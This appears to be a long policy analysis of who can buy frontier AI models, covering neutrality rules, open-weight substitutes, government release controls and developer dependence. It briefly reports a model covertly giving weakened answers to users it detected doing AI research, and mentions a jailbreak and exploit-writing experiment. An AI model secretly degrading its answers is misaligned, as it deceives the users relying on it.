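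Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, charging it more or limiting its requests. That depends on how the rule's phrase "similarly situated" is interpreted. Anthropic could argue that a company about to become part of OpenAI is in a different situation from an independent one, and a court or agency would have to decide whether it is.

The proposal also has two gaps that matter to small developers. It sets no minimum notice period, although Windsurf's trouble came largely from having only a few days to find new capacity. Ramzanali and Rajan also describe the rule as applying to labs that offer an API to outsiders, so a lab that closed its API to everyone and kept its best model for its own apps might escape it.

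Ramzanali and Rajan see four ways to introduce neutrality. Congress could pass a law, which is the option they prefer. The FTC could write a regulation under its existing powers, but would surely face a lawsuit. A court could impose neutrality as a remedy in an antitrust case, but this would be slow and would bind only one lab at a time. The labs could also adopt it voluntarily, though Ramzanali and Rajan doubt they will without political pressure.

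### What existing law and pending bills cover

The bill in Congress that comes closest to addressing this concern is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in June 2026. It would stop large online platforms from favouring their own products, applying their terms in a discriminatory way or using a business customer's private data to compete with that customer. Replit, which makes an AI coding tool, supports the bill.

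The bill might not help Replit much in its dealings with AI labs. According to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026), it applies only to companies with average annual revenue of at least $175 billion whose platforms reach at least 34% of Americans over 12 each month. In March, Brookings put OpenAI's annual revenue at around $20 billion. Google is large enough, but it isn't clear that an interface for developers would count as an online platform. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Congress, and Brookings thought a new law of this kind unlikely in the current political climate.

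A customer rejected by a lab has little recourse under US antitrust law. Brookings explains that the Supreme Court has allowed even monopolists to refuse to deal with competitors in many circumstances. Three leading labs share most of the market, so none is a monopolist, and a company in Windsurf's position would have an even harder case.

Two European laws contain relevant rules, but neither seems to protect a developer whose access to a model is cut off. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans self-preferencing and discriminatory access on the largest platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers the right to switch suppliers on two months' notice and to move their data within 30 days, and from January 2027 suppliers may not charge for the switch. The Next Web's *OpenAI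 to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that no one has yet ruled on whether access to a model counts as a cloud service under the act. Even if it does, the act only protects customers who want to leave a supplier, so it would not help a developer whose supplier dropped it.

### Objections to neutrality

Critics usually complain that such rules discourage investment. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, said that the Grassley–Klobuchar bill would harm American competitiveness and innovation. For AI, the argument is that a lab that spends billions of dollars on a model should be able to reserve it for its own products, and will spend less if it has to share the benefit with competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan worry more about investment in applications, which also falls if founders expect a lab to cut off whoever succeeds.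 Their rule doesn't cap prices, so a lab could recover its costs by charging everyone more.

That freedom creates its own problem. Suppose a lab's API charges for a typical coding user are $25 a month, and the lab sells its own coding app for $20. A competitor that matches the price loses $5 on every user. The lab's app shows the same loss on paper, but the lab pays the $25 to itself. If the computing costs the lab $10, it makes $10 per user while appearing to treat everyone alike. A regulator would have to compare the API price with the price of the lab's own app, and the sample bill doesn't explicitly require that.

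Security is a harder objection to answer. Labs have to refuse some customers, often quickly, as the distillation campaigns against Claude showed. A duty to serve everyone equally might make a lab hesitate, or give a distiller grounds to sue. The sample bill's exceptions are meant to prevent this, but broader exceptions make it easier for a lab to present a commercial decision as a security one. In the Cursor dispute, for example, OpenAI cited Twitter, which it says broke its contract after Musk bought the company. That is a legitimate concern about a customer, but the customer was also a direct competitor. An agency could take months to work out which consideration drove the decision, and a startup without its main model may not last that long.

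A lab that is short of computing power, as Kaplan said Anthropic was in June 2025, has to ration access. The sample bill would allow this as long as the lab didn't put its own apps and affiliates first. It could, for example, cut all customers by the same percentage. But a lab runs its own products and its API on some of the same machines and constantly shifts capacity between them, so outsiders would find it very difficult to check whether it had slowed a competitor's service deliberately. The bill would require labs to publish their rules for setting priorities, but not records of how they applied them.

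Some critics of regulation think that no rule is necessary because a rejected developer can go to another lab. Brookings accepts much of this argument. In March it judged the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to be about equally good at coding, and it doubted that a refusal by one of them would work. It still favours a ban on unreasonable discrimination, because all three now compete for the same business customers and might all refuse the same competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan add that even a lead of a few months can do lasting damage if the leading lab uses it to take over a market for applications. A developer refused by all three labs would have to turn to smaller suppliers or to open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

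## The view that rival and open-weight models will fill the gap

Some people expect restriction to be self-defeating because the lab that restricts its models would lose many developers to the rival labs and open-weight models it hoped to hold back.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argued in June that rival and open-weight models would fill the gap, soon after the US export order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng (2026) also criticizes Anthropic because Fable 5, at launch, gave deliberately weakened answers to people it detected doing research on language models, without telling them. After protests, Anthropic made the practice visible but kept the restriction. Ng expects companies and governments that have watched this to invest in AI that nobody else can switch off, much as China put more effort into making chips once the US limited its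 supply, but concedes that frontier models are hard to train and that these efforts may not succeed.

In July more than 200 companies and other organisations signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. It argues that open weights keep customers from being locked in to one provider and let them save frontier models for problems that need them. The signatories include the investors Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, and app makers such as Notion, Replit and Cognition. Many signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia, which led the effort with Microsoft according to Fortune (2026), sells the chips that run these models, and the investors own stakes in startups that would pay less for AI. Anthropic did not sign, but OpenAI and Google did, although they keep their own best models closed.

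The argument depends on the claims that most applications don't need the best model and that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months.

### How much demand there is for the best model

The most quoted figures on demand come from Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist who says more of the startups in his portfolio now default to smaller or open models. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) uses weekly lists of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one API. The lists show how many tokens each model processed. Tunguz looked up each model's score on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, and counted a model as near the state of the art if it scored within 10% of the best model on that week's list. Between November 2025 and May 2026, about 84% of the tokens went to models below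 that threshold.

A second calculation covers the week of 10 August, when six models processed about 80% of the tokens on the list. Tunguz averaged their scores, weighted by traffic, and got 77% of the best available model's score. Their average price was $0.50 per million tokens, 2.5% of Fable 5's $20.

Tunguz points out that these figures leave out everything customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That probably matters a lot, since a company that only wants Claude has less reason to use a marketplace than one that shops around on price. Token counts also don't show how much customers spend on each model. Suppose customers buy 84 million tokens from cheaper models at $0.50 per million and 16 million from the best models at $20 per million. They would spend $42 on the cheaper models and $320 on the best ones, so the best models would account for 88% of the spending but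 only 16% of the tokens.

Spending data from Ramp, which issues corporate cards, also cover direct purchases. According to Tunguz, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's customers used a month after its launch, and 11% of their spending with Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol, then the most expensive of OpenAI's main models, accounted for about a quarter of their OpenAI tokens. Fable 5 had been unavailable for much of June, which may have kept its share down, but most of these companies evidently managed without it. They would therefore lose little if Anthropic held back only its next flagship. Closing the API would hurt them far more, because they were still buying Anthropic's other models.

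*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a study from New York University's business school, estimates where customers go when prices change. It uses data from August 2025 to February 2026 and sorts products into open and closed groups. When one product's price rose by 10%, use of others in the same group rose by about 1.3%, and use of those in the other group rose by less than 0.1%. Customers who lose access to one closed lab's models would therefore probably try another closed lab first. However, a cutoff is a much bigger shock than a price rise, and the market has changed since February.

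Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, estimates in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23% in July. The closed models' traffic still nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, so open models mostly won new work rather than taking existing work from closed ones. Some companies did switch completely, including the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

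Tunguz accepts that the best model is worth its price for some work, most clearly software architecture and security design. Long tasks are probably another case, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 61%. Interconnects reports that open models are less robust with long inputs and do much worse on some unfamiliar kinds of test.

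One product can also need both kinds of model. A contract-review app might use a cheap model to sort clauses and the best one to interpret the few difficult ones. Nearly all of its tokens would go to the cheap model, but customers may be paying for the interpretation of the difficult clauses.

### How far behind open models are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient, since an open model only has to be within the margin of error of the closed one. When the researchers required the open model to score strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

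Other estimates from about the same time vary widely, even for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the first closed model with an equal score on the Intelligence Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch AI suspects the makers of open models tune them more aggressively to the public tests.

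A near-tie on the Intelligence Index can depend on which tests the index uses. In April the best open models were six points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By August the gap was three points. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both scored 60, against 62 for Fable 5 and 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. Artificial Analysis then revised the index. In November GLM-5.3 scored 32 on the new version, the best open model, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Points on the two versions aren't comparable, but the new tests separate models that the old ones had shown as nearly equal.

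In June, Doubleword, a company that sells AI services, fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on this index. Its *Prediction* (2026) concluded, with some humour, that open models would catch up around 3 December 2026. The November scores suggest that they were still far from catching up.

Hacking ability matters most here because it is what labs withhold. AISI found in July that the best open model was 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months in October. It also describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Writing exploits from published fixes is easier than finding new flaws, but a model that anyone can download can now do part of what Anthropic thought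 too dangerous to sell in April.

So restriction seems to keep a lab around half a year ahead in cybersecurity. Supporters of restriction can reply that this is all they want, since defenders need the time to fix their software. Because open models lag by four to eight months, they are little help to an ordinary developer during a short delay, such as the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, but they would limit the harm from a delay of a year or more.

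The lag could be longer than Epoch AI's figures show, because Epoch measures it against models that people outside the labs have been able to test, and a lab may keep its best model to itself. If Chinese labs rely on distillation as much as Anthropic believes, closing the APIs would also lengthen the lag by slowing down the models expected to fill the gap.

### Kimi K3 and the cost of a finished task

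The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July gave the strongest support so far to the view that open models can replace closed ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Results were more mixed across the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

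K3's price per output token was also half of Sol's, but the cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as their price. A model priced at $15 per million tokens that uses 2,000 tokens on a task costs 3 cents, the same as one priced at $30 that uses 1,000. K3 produced about 130 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, against a median of about 63 million. Taboga therefore compares the cost of running the whole set of tests.

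| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of all the tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

By this measure K3 was 29% cheaper than Sol, not 50%. It was also the slowest of these models, and a model that writes twice as many tokens at half the speed takes four times as long to respond. Tunguz's 2.5% figure is also a price per token, so the real saving from cheap models could be larger or smaller.

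Within days of the release, Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers. Taboga uses this to argue that weights are only one part of a service. A customer also needs servers, search, software that connects the model to its tools, and a company that will accept legal responsibility if something goes wrong. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so a company of five would normally rent it from a host. Artificial Analysis lists more than 15 hosts for K3.1 Pro, so a developer rejected by one can use the same model through another, a protection that no closed lab offers.

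A few days after K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. Some commentators think US labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. If labs do this, a strong open model helps even the developers who never use it, because labs have more to lose by withholding a model when customers have an alternative.

### Why a company gives its model away

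In Xu and colleagues' theory, when a company publishes more about its model, developers who build on it can switch to a rival more easily later. The company may still publish a great deal, even the weights, because openness also makes its own model cheaper to adapt, so developers use it more and pay more in fees.

Let η be the model's openness, Q the amount of work the builder has put into adapting it, and k the strength of learning, meaning how much that work reduces the cost of staying with the same model. When a rival arrives and charges the same price, the builder stays if

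kQ ≥ η.

The left side is the advantage of experience, and the right side is how much openness helps the rival. The company can satisfy the condition by publishing less or by cutting its fee to raise Q.

In one of the paper's illustrations, openness runs from 0 to 1.5, and the fee is either 2.50 or 0.50. When k is 0.1, the company does best to charge the high fee, publish everything and let the builder leave. When k is 0.2, it keeps the high fee but cuts openness to 0.33. When k is 0.26, it charges the low fee and raises openness to 1.41. A company can therefore be very open either because it has given up on keeping its customers or because it is confident they will stay.

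A law that requires openness can therefore hurt the builder. A company that must publish everything may no longer be able to keep the builder from switching, so it loses its reason to charge a low fee. The builder then pays more and adapts the model less, and this loss can outweigh the benefit of being able to switch more easily later. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. It can disappear if the builder's experience carries over to other models.

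The theory leaves out companies that make their money from something other than models. Taboga notes that a firm that controls the cloud, the hardware or the customer relationship gains when models become cheap. Share prices after K3's release fit this. Shares in Zhipu, Z.ai's parent company, fell 35% and MiniMax's fell 17%, while those of Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open models but have other large businesses, fell about 1%. Other news moved markets on the same days, so this is only suggestive. But it raises a doubt about the supply of open models, because labs with no other business suffer most when a competitor gives away something better.

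### What could end the supply

Companies that release model weights can stop doing so. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but it did not release those of Muse Spark, which it launched in 2026 through its own apps and an API. On 3 December DeepSeek committed to open weights but announced that each open release will need separate approval from the one required to offer the model online. The company will compare each candidate for open release with the strongest open and closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so its most capable models will face the closest scrutiny.

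Licences matter too. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the weights. Kimi K3 has a modified version (Forkast, 2026), and Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 restricts large hosting companies. A small developer might never notice such a clause but could still lose a host because of it.

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so their future also depends on Beijing. The highest American entry in Artificial Analysis's latest ranking of large open models is Amazon's Ergo, in third place. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to an account affiliated with state television, foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and APIs, but the controls would cover transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*,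 2026). Open models are hard to cut off because users can run the weights abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the registration for open release, so the rules don't amount to a ban. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't settled how to balance them.

The US might also restrict these models. In July, Lambert warned in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that Washington could ban or indefinitely delay open models above roughly the level of GPT-5.5. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had neither done so nor put the Chinese labs on its main trade blacklist, though narrower measures such as procurement bans were under way. Australia and the Czech Republic have barred DeepSeek's products from government systems. A developer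 with government customers may therefore be unable to use Chinese models, even on its own servers with no data sent to China.

Neither government can easily recall weights that people have already downloaded. A developer with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using it after every lab had closed its API, if the law still allowed it. But the copy would not improve, and Lambert points out that companies build products on open models expecting better ones to follow.

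## Whether restrictions are temporary or lasting

A developer can wait out a two-week delay, but a year's delay would leave its product a generation or more behind those of the labs and their chosen partners. Supporters of restriction expect short delays and point to the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Others think the limited releases of 2026 began a permanent change in who can buy the best models.

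### Three pressures that narrow access

In *Cut Off*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the restrictions will be permanent because security concerns, scarce computing power and government involvement each narrow access to frontier models, and each makes the other two worse.

Labs have security reasons to let defenders have dangerous abilities before attackers do, and to fight distillation. Leicht treats distillation as an economic threat. If a copy appears six months after the original, the lab has only those six months to earn back its research costs. Leicht therefore expects labs to add identity checks and stricter default limits even if no government asks for them.

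The argument about computing power starts from a difference between AI and ordinary software. Another copy of a finished program costs a software company almost nothing, so the company wants every customer who will pay. An AI lab has to run its model for every request, on chips that can handle only so many at once. If a lab can produce 100 billion tokens a day and already sells them all at $10 per million, a new customer who wants a billion tokens a day would displace $10,000 of daily sales, however little the electricity costs. New customers still have some value to such a lab, for example because extra demand lets it raise prices, but a startup or a country can't count on access just because it is willing to pay.

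Leicht notes that Anthropic was so short of chips that it looked for spare capacity in a data centre belonging to its rival xAI. OpenAI also rationed access to its fastest service. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) promised a very fast version of the model on chips from the manufacturer Cerebras, but only for some customers while the company added capacity.

Leicht doesn't expect better efficiency to solve the problem, because it makes last year's abilities cheap while the newest ones keep getting more expensive. List prices since then give mixed support for this view. The price of Anthropic's best public model fell from $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 to $40 for Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's rose from $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

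Scarcity alone would lead to high prices and quotas, since a lab can sell to the highest bidder without checking who that is. Google does something like this, offering Gemini 4 Hydrogen on every tier of its API but Carbon only on the paid tier (Releasebot, *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). Scarcity leads to vetting when it combines with the other two pressures. A lab with more demand than chips loses little by turning away customers it considers risky. Security fears also bring in the government, which can then use its control for other purposes. Leicht suggests that it might reserve scarce tokens for American firms, use access as leverage in trade talks, or delay a model that could expose software flaws its spies rely on.

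Leicht predicts that a new frontier model will reach people in this order:

1. US national security agencies, which may hold it back or use it first.
2. Trusted defenders, mostly American companies.
3. Firms that pass demanding identity and security checks.
4. Everyone else, through chatbots, coding agents and the products of a few large startups.

The public would get practically unlimited use of a model only once its successor had entered the same sequence. An independent developer in the last group could use the frontier model but couldn't build on it. Leicht doesn't welcome this future and thinks governments could still avoid much of it, mainly by building more data centres and strengthening defences against cyber and biological attacks. Allied countries could also offer American data centres cheap energy in return for guaranteed access.

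### Whether labs can afford to sell to a few

Dean Ball, who worked for a time in the Trump administration, argued on 26 June that restriction is very expensive for labs (quoted in Willison, 2026). He writes that labs earn back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release when it is widely available. Rivals then catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay cuts into those few months. Ball adds that the companies building data centres assume they will have customers all over the world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve a hundred government-approved companies.

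Ball had already announced a move to OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, and OpenAI had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 on the day Ball's post appeared. Ball therefore had an interest in the outcome, but the economic argument could still be right.

Ball and Leicht agree that a lab has only a few months to profit from a model. Leicht infers that labs will guard the model's outputs, while Ball infers that they have to sell the model quickly and widely. As a rough estimate, if a model earns the same amount every day for 150 days and then nothing, a 13-day delay costs the lab about 9% of its revenue from the model, and a 63-day delay costs 42%.

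That calculation assumes that rivals keep releasing models while a lab waits. If the government delays every American lab equally, each lab's American competitors also release their models later, and much of the loss disappears. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* points out that Chinese labs would still gain. Ball's argument therefore applies more strongly to a lab that restricts its model alone than to a government, which doesn't bear the loss directly and can keep a restriction going for longer than a lab would.

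The cost of delay also depends on whether the lab has spare chips. A lab that can sell all its capacity can run older models in the meantime and lose only the extra revenue the new model would have earned, while a lab with idle chips loses the whole sale. So Leicht's argument should be more persuasive during a chip shortage, and Ball's should be more persuasive once new data centres have opened.

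### Models that stay inside the labs

In late June, while Fable 5 was off the market, some AI safety researchers outside the labs feared that the current models might be the last generation labs would deploy widely. They thought it more likely than not that labs would keep private any AI system better than every human AI researcher until the labs had built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

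On this view, the gap between insiders and outsiders matters more as progress speeds up. Outsiders with a three-month-old model have 84% of the insiders' ability if abilities double every year, but only half if they double every three months. Insiders can also keep an advantage after a model goes on sale, because they can use it without the public version's safeguards, run it at a scale few customers can afford and train it further for their own tasks.

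One argument against restrictions lasting is that labs need to sell better models to keep their revenue growing. But a lab could keep improving the model it already sells, partly by distilling a stronger one it keeps private. It could also show the stronger model privately to investors, take government money or find other ways to earn from it. Distillation seems the most practical of these options, but it would work only while no rival sold something clearly better.

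The prediction about timing was too pessimistic, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all made stronger models generally available since June. The prediction about AI that outdoes every human researcher is still untested. The labs don't routinely publish the dates when their unreleased models were ready, so outsiders can't reliably measure the delay between readiness and release.

### How long the delays of 2026 lasted

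The delays that outsiders can measure run from the first limited release to general sale.

| Model | First limited release | General release | Days between | Who chose the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | 7 April | 9 June | 63 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 | US government |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July | No date given at launch | Unknown | Google |
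| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Planned for the following week | About 7 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October | 10 November | About 14 | Google |
| Claude Mythos models with full hacking ability | 7 April | None by 5 December | 242 so far | Anthropic, later with the government |

For general-purpose models, the delays have become shorter. OpenAI started a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*) and planned to reach paying ChatGPT users and the API within a week (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were both on general sale by the end of November. This is roughly what one would expect from Ball's argument.

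Leicht's prediction fits the strongest hacking abilities much better, which Anthropic still reserves for vetted organisations. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google had reserved its security model for governments and trusted partners and had not published selection criteria or a release date.

Labs now have permanent programmes for managing even short release delays. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes a scheme Google has set up to give defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies early access to advanced models. A lab with such a scheme can easily add a limited-access stage to every launch, and could lengthen that stage later.

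The table understates the full wait because it starts when the first outsiders got each model. It leaves out the time when only the lab's staff could use the model, any government review before the limited release, and the 19 days when Fable 5 was off the market after the June export order. For models released since August, the last column shows only what is publicly known. The government has kept its review rules secret, so a delay that looks like a lab's own choice may have followed an official request.

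### What the US government controls

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how it works. Agencies develop a secret test of hacking ability and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Labs can then volunteer to let the government examine such a model for 30 days before the lab releases it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because that period covers only the time before the limited release.

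The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) attributes that clause to Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks helped keep the scheme voluntary and the review period short. According to Just Security, the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing scheme without congressional authority, and courts would have blocked an attempt.

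The government could still take a model off the market without a licensing law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic. Other labs could see what might happen to them if they refused a voluntary request.

OpenAI received such a request before it launched GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) put the number of approved customers at about 20. The list was secret and startups had no way to apply, according to Steptoe. OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July. The model was available in ChatGPT and the API the next day,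 as Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) confirms.

In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the GPT-5.6 delay as a sign that the government was applying a policy to the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. In July, CNBC's sources said the government was also deciding which companies could join Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) adds that the White House still called participation voluntary.

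In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps amount to licensing in practice, though no single step does. Together, they let the government set standards for a model, choose its first users and decide when the public can have it. Conner worries that a president could use this power to favour one lab over another, and wants Congress to pass rules that give labs access to the courts.

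The administration reportedly finished the detailed rules in early August but didn't publish them. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still didn't know which models the rules cover. In June, Ball had similarly written in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody knew what a lab had to do to get approval, and that the administration itself didn't seem to know.

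The evidence that the government is licensing models in practice is strong for June and July, when OpenAI changed its launch plan and waited for permission. It is weaker for the autumn, when OpenAI planned to sell GPT-6 Astra widely within a week despite its "Critical" cyber rating. If the government approves every model that quickly, the system will do most developers little harm. But it lacks the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that a normal licensing law would have, so officials could make the next delay much longer and developers would have no date to plan around.

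On 29 September the government and leading AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines concern how labs manage their own risks and don't directly affect who can buy a model.

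### Evidence that would favour each side

The effect of a delay depends on how often the lab finishes a new model. If a lab finishes one every 90 days and the public waits 14 days for each, the public has the lab's newest model 84% of the time. If the public waits 90 days, it never has the newest model, which is the situation Leicht predicts.

Anthropic's June launch only partly fits that prediction. Vetted users did move on to a newer model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced the same day it released Fable 5 to the public. But the public lagged behind vetted users mainly in security.

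Several developments would support Leicht's view:

- Delays for general-purpose models get longer over several launches.
- A lab keeps its best model out of its API for months while selling it in its own apps.
- The government starts approving ordinary API customers as well as cyber defenders.
- Labs keep vetting customers after new data centres have ended the shortage of chips.

Ball's view would gain support if labs ended the limited stage early whenever a rival launched a better model, or opened their restricted security models once defenders had fixed the worst flaws. Published government rules with a firm deadline would also suggest that delays will stay short. Higher prices alone wouldn't support either view, because a lab might raise them to ration scarce chips or because customers are willing to pay more.

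## How badly a builder is hurt when a model is withdrawn

Withdrawing a model can hurt developers more than delaying its release, because they may already have built software around it and sold that software to customers. Dependence risk is the loss a business should expect from the chance that its supplier withdraws a model, makes it worse or raises its price. The loss depends on how much of the business needs that particular model, how good the best alternative is and how long switching takes.

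In 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer without notice, while OpenAI gave one large customer, Cursor, 76 days' notice of a cutoff and then canceled the cutoff.

### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June it received the export order against foreign nationals and disabled the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company objected that no lab could release a new model if governments recalled models over jailbreaks this narrow.

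Developers had no time to prepare, but they had an obvious substitute in Opus 4.8. The order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku worked throughout, according to *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* by the software vendor Cosmic. Developers could move to Opus 4.8 without a new contract or a new API, and its output price was half Fable 5's. RAXXO Studios wrote in *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it moved its automated work to Opus 4.8 only days after it had begun to rely on the newer model.

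Gartner advised companies to choose a substitute according to the risk of each task, rather than accept Anthropic's automatic fallback to older models for everything. A weaker model may sort a law firm's email well enough but miss an unusual liability clause.

The research firm Forrester thought the shutdown was unlikely to have hurt large companies much, because few of them could have built anything important on Fable 5 in the three days after its launch. But Forrester's *Total Recall* warns that the next suspension might come later in a model's life, when far more software depends on it. It also advises American companies against switching to a foreign supplier, since a European or Chinese model would be subject to another government and its export rules.

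Access returned in stages. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day on Anthropic's own platform and apps. The outage lasted longer for developers who bought access through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud than for those with a direct Anthropic account.

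The restored model was also slightly different. Anthropic wrote that its stricter classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interfered with some harmless coding requests. A developer who had tested a product on 11 June would have needed to test it again in July. Paid subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that they had to pay for it based on usage.

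### What happened to traffic on OpenRouter

The best public data on where developers went come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog study of OpenRouter's June traffic, concludes that Anthropic lost customers to Z.ai, the Chinese lab behind the GLM models. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% two weeks later, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7%.

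The figure of zero is wrong. The study's daily table shows an older model, GLM-5.1, processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, so the weekly GLM shares evidently include only GLM-5.2. The table below adds GLM-5.1 and converts Anthropic's share into tokens. The third GLM figure is approximate because the daily data omit 21 June.

| Week | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's traffic | Anthropic's share | GLM's share, both versions |
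|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 4.6 | 19.1% | 1.8% |
| 9–15 June | 29 | 6.0 | 20.7% | 1.3% |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 5.7 | 17.7% | about 8% |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 5.6 | 17.6% | 7.2% |

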